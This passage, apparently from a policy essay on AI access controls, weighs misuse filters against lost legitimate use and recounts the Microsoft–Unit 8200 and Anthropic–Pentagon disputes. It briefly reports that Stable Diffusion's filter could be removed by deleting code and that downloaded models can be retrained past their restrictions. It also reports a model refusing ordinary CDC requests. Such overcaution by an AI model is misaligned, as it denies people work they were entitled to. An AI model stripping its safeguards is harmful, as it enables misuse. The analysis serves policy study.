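These terms give a private company wide discretion over who gets to use a powerful tool. Shevlane considers this objection and replies that structured access doesn't require companies to have this discretion, because governments could regulate access decisions or developers could hand them to an outside body. US officials already help review Specialized Access, but for most customers the company that sells the model still decides.

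### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Nearly every restriction stops some legitimate use along with the misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They count only intentional harm as misuse, but their method, which multiplies two ratios, also works for the broader definition.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

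Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the legitimate uses caught)

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it removes. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it and any loss of privacy.

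Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are misuse. Its filter catches 90% of the misuses and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000 requests. It stops 900 misuses and 9,990 legitimate requests, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. Because legitimate requests outnumber misuses by 999 to one, even a 1% error rate affects a lot of people.

A filter that stops about 11 legitimate requests for each misuse may still be worth having. If every block prevents all the harm or good a request would have done, the filter breaks even when the average misuse does about 11 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. Preventing a fraud that empties someone's savings would easily justify that many wrongful blocks, but preventing a rude poem probably wouldn't.

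When people are sent to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, a wrongful block harms honest users less. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to them, the break-even point falls from about 11 to about 2, assuming the weaker model is no help to someone with bad intentions.

Vetting can improve the result further, because filters tend to wrongly block people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security testers. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,990 wrongly blocked requests come from such professionals, and the provider vets them and turns off the filter for them. The table shows the results if 10 of the 1,000 misuses come from their approved accounts, and if poor vetting raises that number to 100.

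| Arrangement | Misuses stopped | Misuses missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for everyone | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Careful vetting, with no filter for approved users | 891 | 109 | 1,990 | 31% |
| Poor vetting, with no filter for approved users | 810 | 190 | 1,990 | 29% |

Compared with filtering everyone, careful vetting spares 8,000 legitimate requests and lets through only nine more misuses. Poor vetting lets through 90 more, yet the share of blocks that are correct is almost the same in both cases. A provider that tracked only this share could therefore fail to notice that its vetting was poor. The extra misuses may also be more serious than average, since approved users often get a more capable model.

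Providers can count their blocks and the complaints about them, but they can't count misuses that nobody notices. They therefore have to guess at some of the most important numbers when deciding what restrictions to set.

### Requests that look the same

Anderljung and Hazell point out that a criminal and a security professional could both ask a language model for the most effective ways to break into a network, and that the developer often doesn't know enough about the situation to tell which of them is asking. Requests for phishing emails raise the same problem.

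This is a serious objection to relying on filters, because the missing facts are outside the conversation, and a more capable model would not solve that problem. On this view, it is usually better to intervene later, when other people can see what someone has done with an answer. An email provider can notice that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers, and a bank can question an unusual payment. Such defences can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it.

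Anderljung and Hazell think that providers should sometimes restrict a capability itself. The case is strongest when later defences are inadequate, the possible harm is great and the restriction leaves most legitimate use alone. An attack with a new poison meets the first two conditions, since it could kill many people before anyone could respond. They propose that companies offer drug-discovery models only as online services that withhold very toxic compounds, and let researchers who need those compounds apply for approval. A ban on apps that exist only to undress people in photographs is easier to justify, because such apps have hardly any legitimate use.

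Anthropic also accepts that purpose is hard to judge in biology, and gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. But it treats this ambiguity as a reason to block more requests, because a skilled attacker could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The company judged that Fable 5 could give such an attacker help they couldn't find elsewhere, and that the result might be catastrophic.

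The disagreement therefore depends on how bad the worst misuse could be and whether anyone could stop it later. Relying on later defences is reasonable for scam emails but much harder to justify for biological weapons, where it means waiting to see what someone does with an answer. Computer security is between the two, since defenders can repair many flaws if they find them first. Anthropic's list of prohibited security uses includes some techniques that defenders regularly use. Anthropic blocks these because they help attackers more.

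Vetting users tells a company some facts it would otherwise lack, such as who is asking and whether they have permission to test a network. This makes it a sensible compromise for capabilities that are dangerous but widely useful. The company still has to decide where to set the limit, and outsiders can't easily check its estimate of how dangerous its model is.

### Models that people can download

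Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then download the model and run it themselves. Researchers can study and improve it, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company.

Most of these controls become much less effective once users have their own copies of a model. The developer can't vet someone who gets a copy from a friend, see what they ask, or suspend them. Users can often remove a filter that comes with the model. According to Anderljung and Hazell, people could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Shevlane points out that users can also retrain a model to do something its developer deliberately left out. This takes more effort than deleting a filter, but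 only one person has to do it before others can share the result. If the developer later discovers a dangerous use, it can't recall the copies.

Restrictions on an online model also become less useful once people can download an equally good one, though they may still give defenders time before that happens. Anthropic uses similar reasoning for Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many of them could find the same flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can repair it.

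Some misuses require materials as well as a model, and governments and companies can control access to those materials. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and many countries restrict the chemicals used to make chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell think such controls probably matter even more than restrictions on the AI. But someone who wants to fake a voice or make a fake nude image of a classmate needs no controlled materials. If the model can be downloaded, its developer can do little more than forbid these uses in the licence.

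## When a customer ignores or disputes the permitted uses

Written limits on use include licences for downloadable models and usage policies, which are lists of forbidden uses that customers of an online service accept. Large customers often negotiate their own contract clauses, which may loosen the policy or add to it. A written limit is effective only if it has a clear ban, a way to detect violations, and a penalty that matters to the violator.

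For example, the voice-cloning company could forbid publishers to use a narrator's voice in advertisements. Suppose a publisher does it anyway, and the narrator hears her voice in a radio advertisement. She complains, and the company closes the publisher's account. The ban works here because the advertisement was public and the publisher needed the account. The company would probably never have known if the publisher had used the voice in a private sales presentation. And if a rival offered the same service, the publisher could switch to it.

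A provider can also sue, but courts usually compensate a party to a contract only for its own losses, and the provider may have lost nothing and even earned fees from the forbidden use. People harmed by the misuse generally can't enforce a contract they didn't sign. The main penalty is therefore to end the service, which means the provider loses a customer.

### Licences for downloadable models

A developer can't cut off access to a model that a customer has already downloaded. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids a list of uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same bans on the next user. The bans can therefore apply to people BigScience has never heard of, but BigScience can't see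 whether they comply.

Developers often learn of a breach by chance. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army published a paper about a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. Meta said its rules forbade this, but it couldn't take back the downloaded model. Suing is also difficult, partly because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. If the user got a copy from someone else and never agreed to the licence, the developer may have no contract to enforce and need to rely on copyright instead.

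Such licences probably influence organisations with a reputation to protect. A hospital's lawyers are likely to read the licence and advise against a forbidden use, even if nobody would check.

### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its cloud service, Azure, for mass surveillance of civilians. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm to help, and said in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. In the same statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

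On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* identifies it as Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, and gives the collection's reported size as about 8,000 terabytes. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In late September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records of the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services by Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

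The investigators relied on Microsoft's own contracts, financial statements and correspondence, and did not look at the ministry's data. This respected a promise of privacy that most customers want from a cloud company, and the records still confirmed part of the story. But Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May, when it found nothing wrong. Business records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data, but not whether the files contain phone calls or satellite pictures.

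Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more about the unit's use of Azure than headquarters did. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites unnamed sources who said a later inquiry examined whether employees there had fully informed the company's leaders. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026, as did several other managers. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes his departure directly to the review's findings. If local staff withheld information, the case is a warning against relying on account teams to report misuse, since their jobs depend on keeping the customer.

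Rights groups, including EFF, wrote to Microsoft that month asking it to publish its findings. Microsoft has released a *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the company has also introduced stricter rules for work in conflict zones.

The cut-off may not have reduced the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official said the decision had done "no damage"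 to the military's capabilities. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had campaigned against the contract, complained that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and kept most of its contract with the military. Neither is impartial, since the official had a reason to play down the effect and Nasr had a reason to demand more.

The terms still gave Microsoft grounds to withdraw services from a government customer, and gave employees and reporters a standard to hold the company to. But Microsoft acted on them only after journalists had uncovered how the customer was using the services.

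### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the limits themselves. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic began supplying a special version, Claude Gov, through partner companies. Its usage policy allowed some work that was not permitted for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

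In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

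Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that a promise to act lawfully was not enough to address its concerns about surveillance, because AI makes surveillance possible that existing law was not written to cover. A supplier can ordinarily decide what it is willing to sell, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Both restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

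The Pentagon argued that elected leaders should decide how a country fights because, unlike a company's executives, they answer to voters, Congress and the courts for military operations. It also argued that phrases such as "mass surveillance" are open to interpretation, and that an officer can't wait mid-operation for a supplier's opinion. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If every supplier set its own limits, the military would have to keep track of them all. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses once operations depend on its product.

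The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". There was a little evidence that restrictions could hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the military used a different version. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. It identified nothing the company had done to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

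One can accept the government's principle and conclude only that the Pentagon should buy from someone else, which both sides agreed it could do. The lawsuits were about whether it could also punish Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Her case concerned section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law applies to covert acts, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

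She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The punishment came the day after Amodei publicly explained his refusal, and in its justification the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with the company.

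On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, it could count as a risk even if it denied the military a function openly and with good intentions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

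The majority found no retaliation because it thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views about AI regulation. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond. It also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether instead of examining how each contractor used it.

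Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts, and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection. It argues that the majority defined "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, which describes what every AI company does when it trains a model.

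The courts disagreed less about the law than the results suggest. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower than the 2018 law. But the courts did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", so it is hard to believe that the company's public criticism played no part. In the majority's favour, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the clause.

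Lin's ruling blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under section 3252. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse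 (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What would make a limit bind

At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer said that the company could not stop Claude from working on military systems, change it, turn it off or see how the military was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). This was a good answer to the charge that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but it also meant that the two restrictions had depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did.

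A provider needs to see something of how its model is used to enforce a limit, but a military customer has good reasons to refuse. Few armies would let a supplier read their intelligence queries, and a supplier that could also switch off the model would pose the risk the Pentagon described. An independent inspector with a security clearance could be a compromise. Claude Gov already records risk scores for the requests it receives, though Anthropic can't see them. An inspector could check the high-scoring requests and report breaches without revealing operations to the company.

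The provider must also be willing and able to withdraw. Microsoft withdrew a few services and kept the rest of the contract, so it risked little and put little pressure on the ministry. Anthropic was willing to lose all of the Pentagon's business, but the Pentagon could do more damage in return. The company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, partly because defence contractors might stop using Claude, a risk other suppliers will have noticed. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Trump also barred vendors from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that American forces depend on. Under that rule, a supplier that discovered a breach could not immediately cut off the model.

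Even a credible threat achieves little if the customer can easily go elsewhere. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon was moving its work to systems that included OpenAI's and Google's models, and had completed about two-thirds of the move by June. By September it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work, according to Constantin. Anthropic kept its principles, but it could not control what the Pentagon did with another company's model.

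Being hard to replace would help a provider against most customers, but a government can compel an essential supplier, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. Congress could address the problem of substitutes by banning particular uses by statute. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude those uses, whichever company supplied the model. Someone would still have to find out if the military broke the law.
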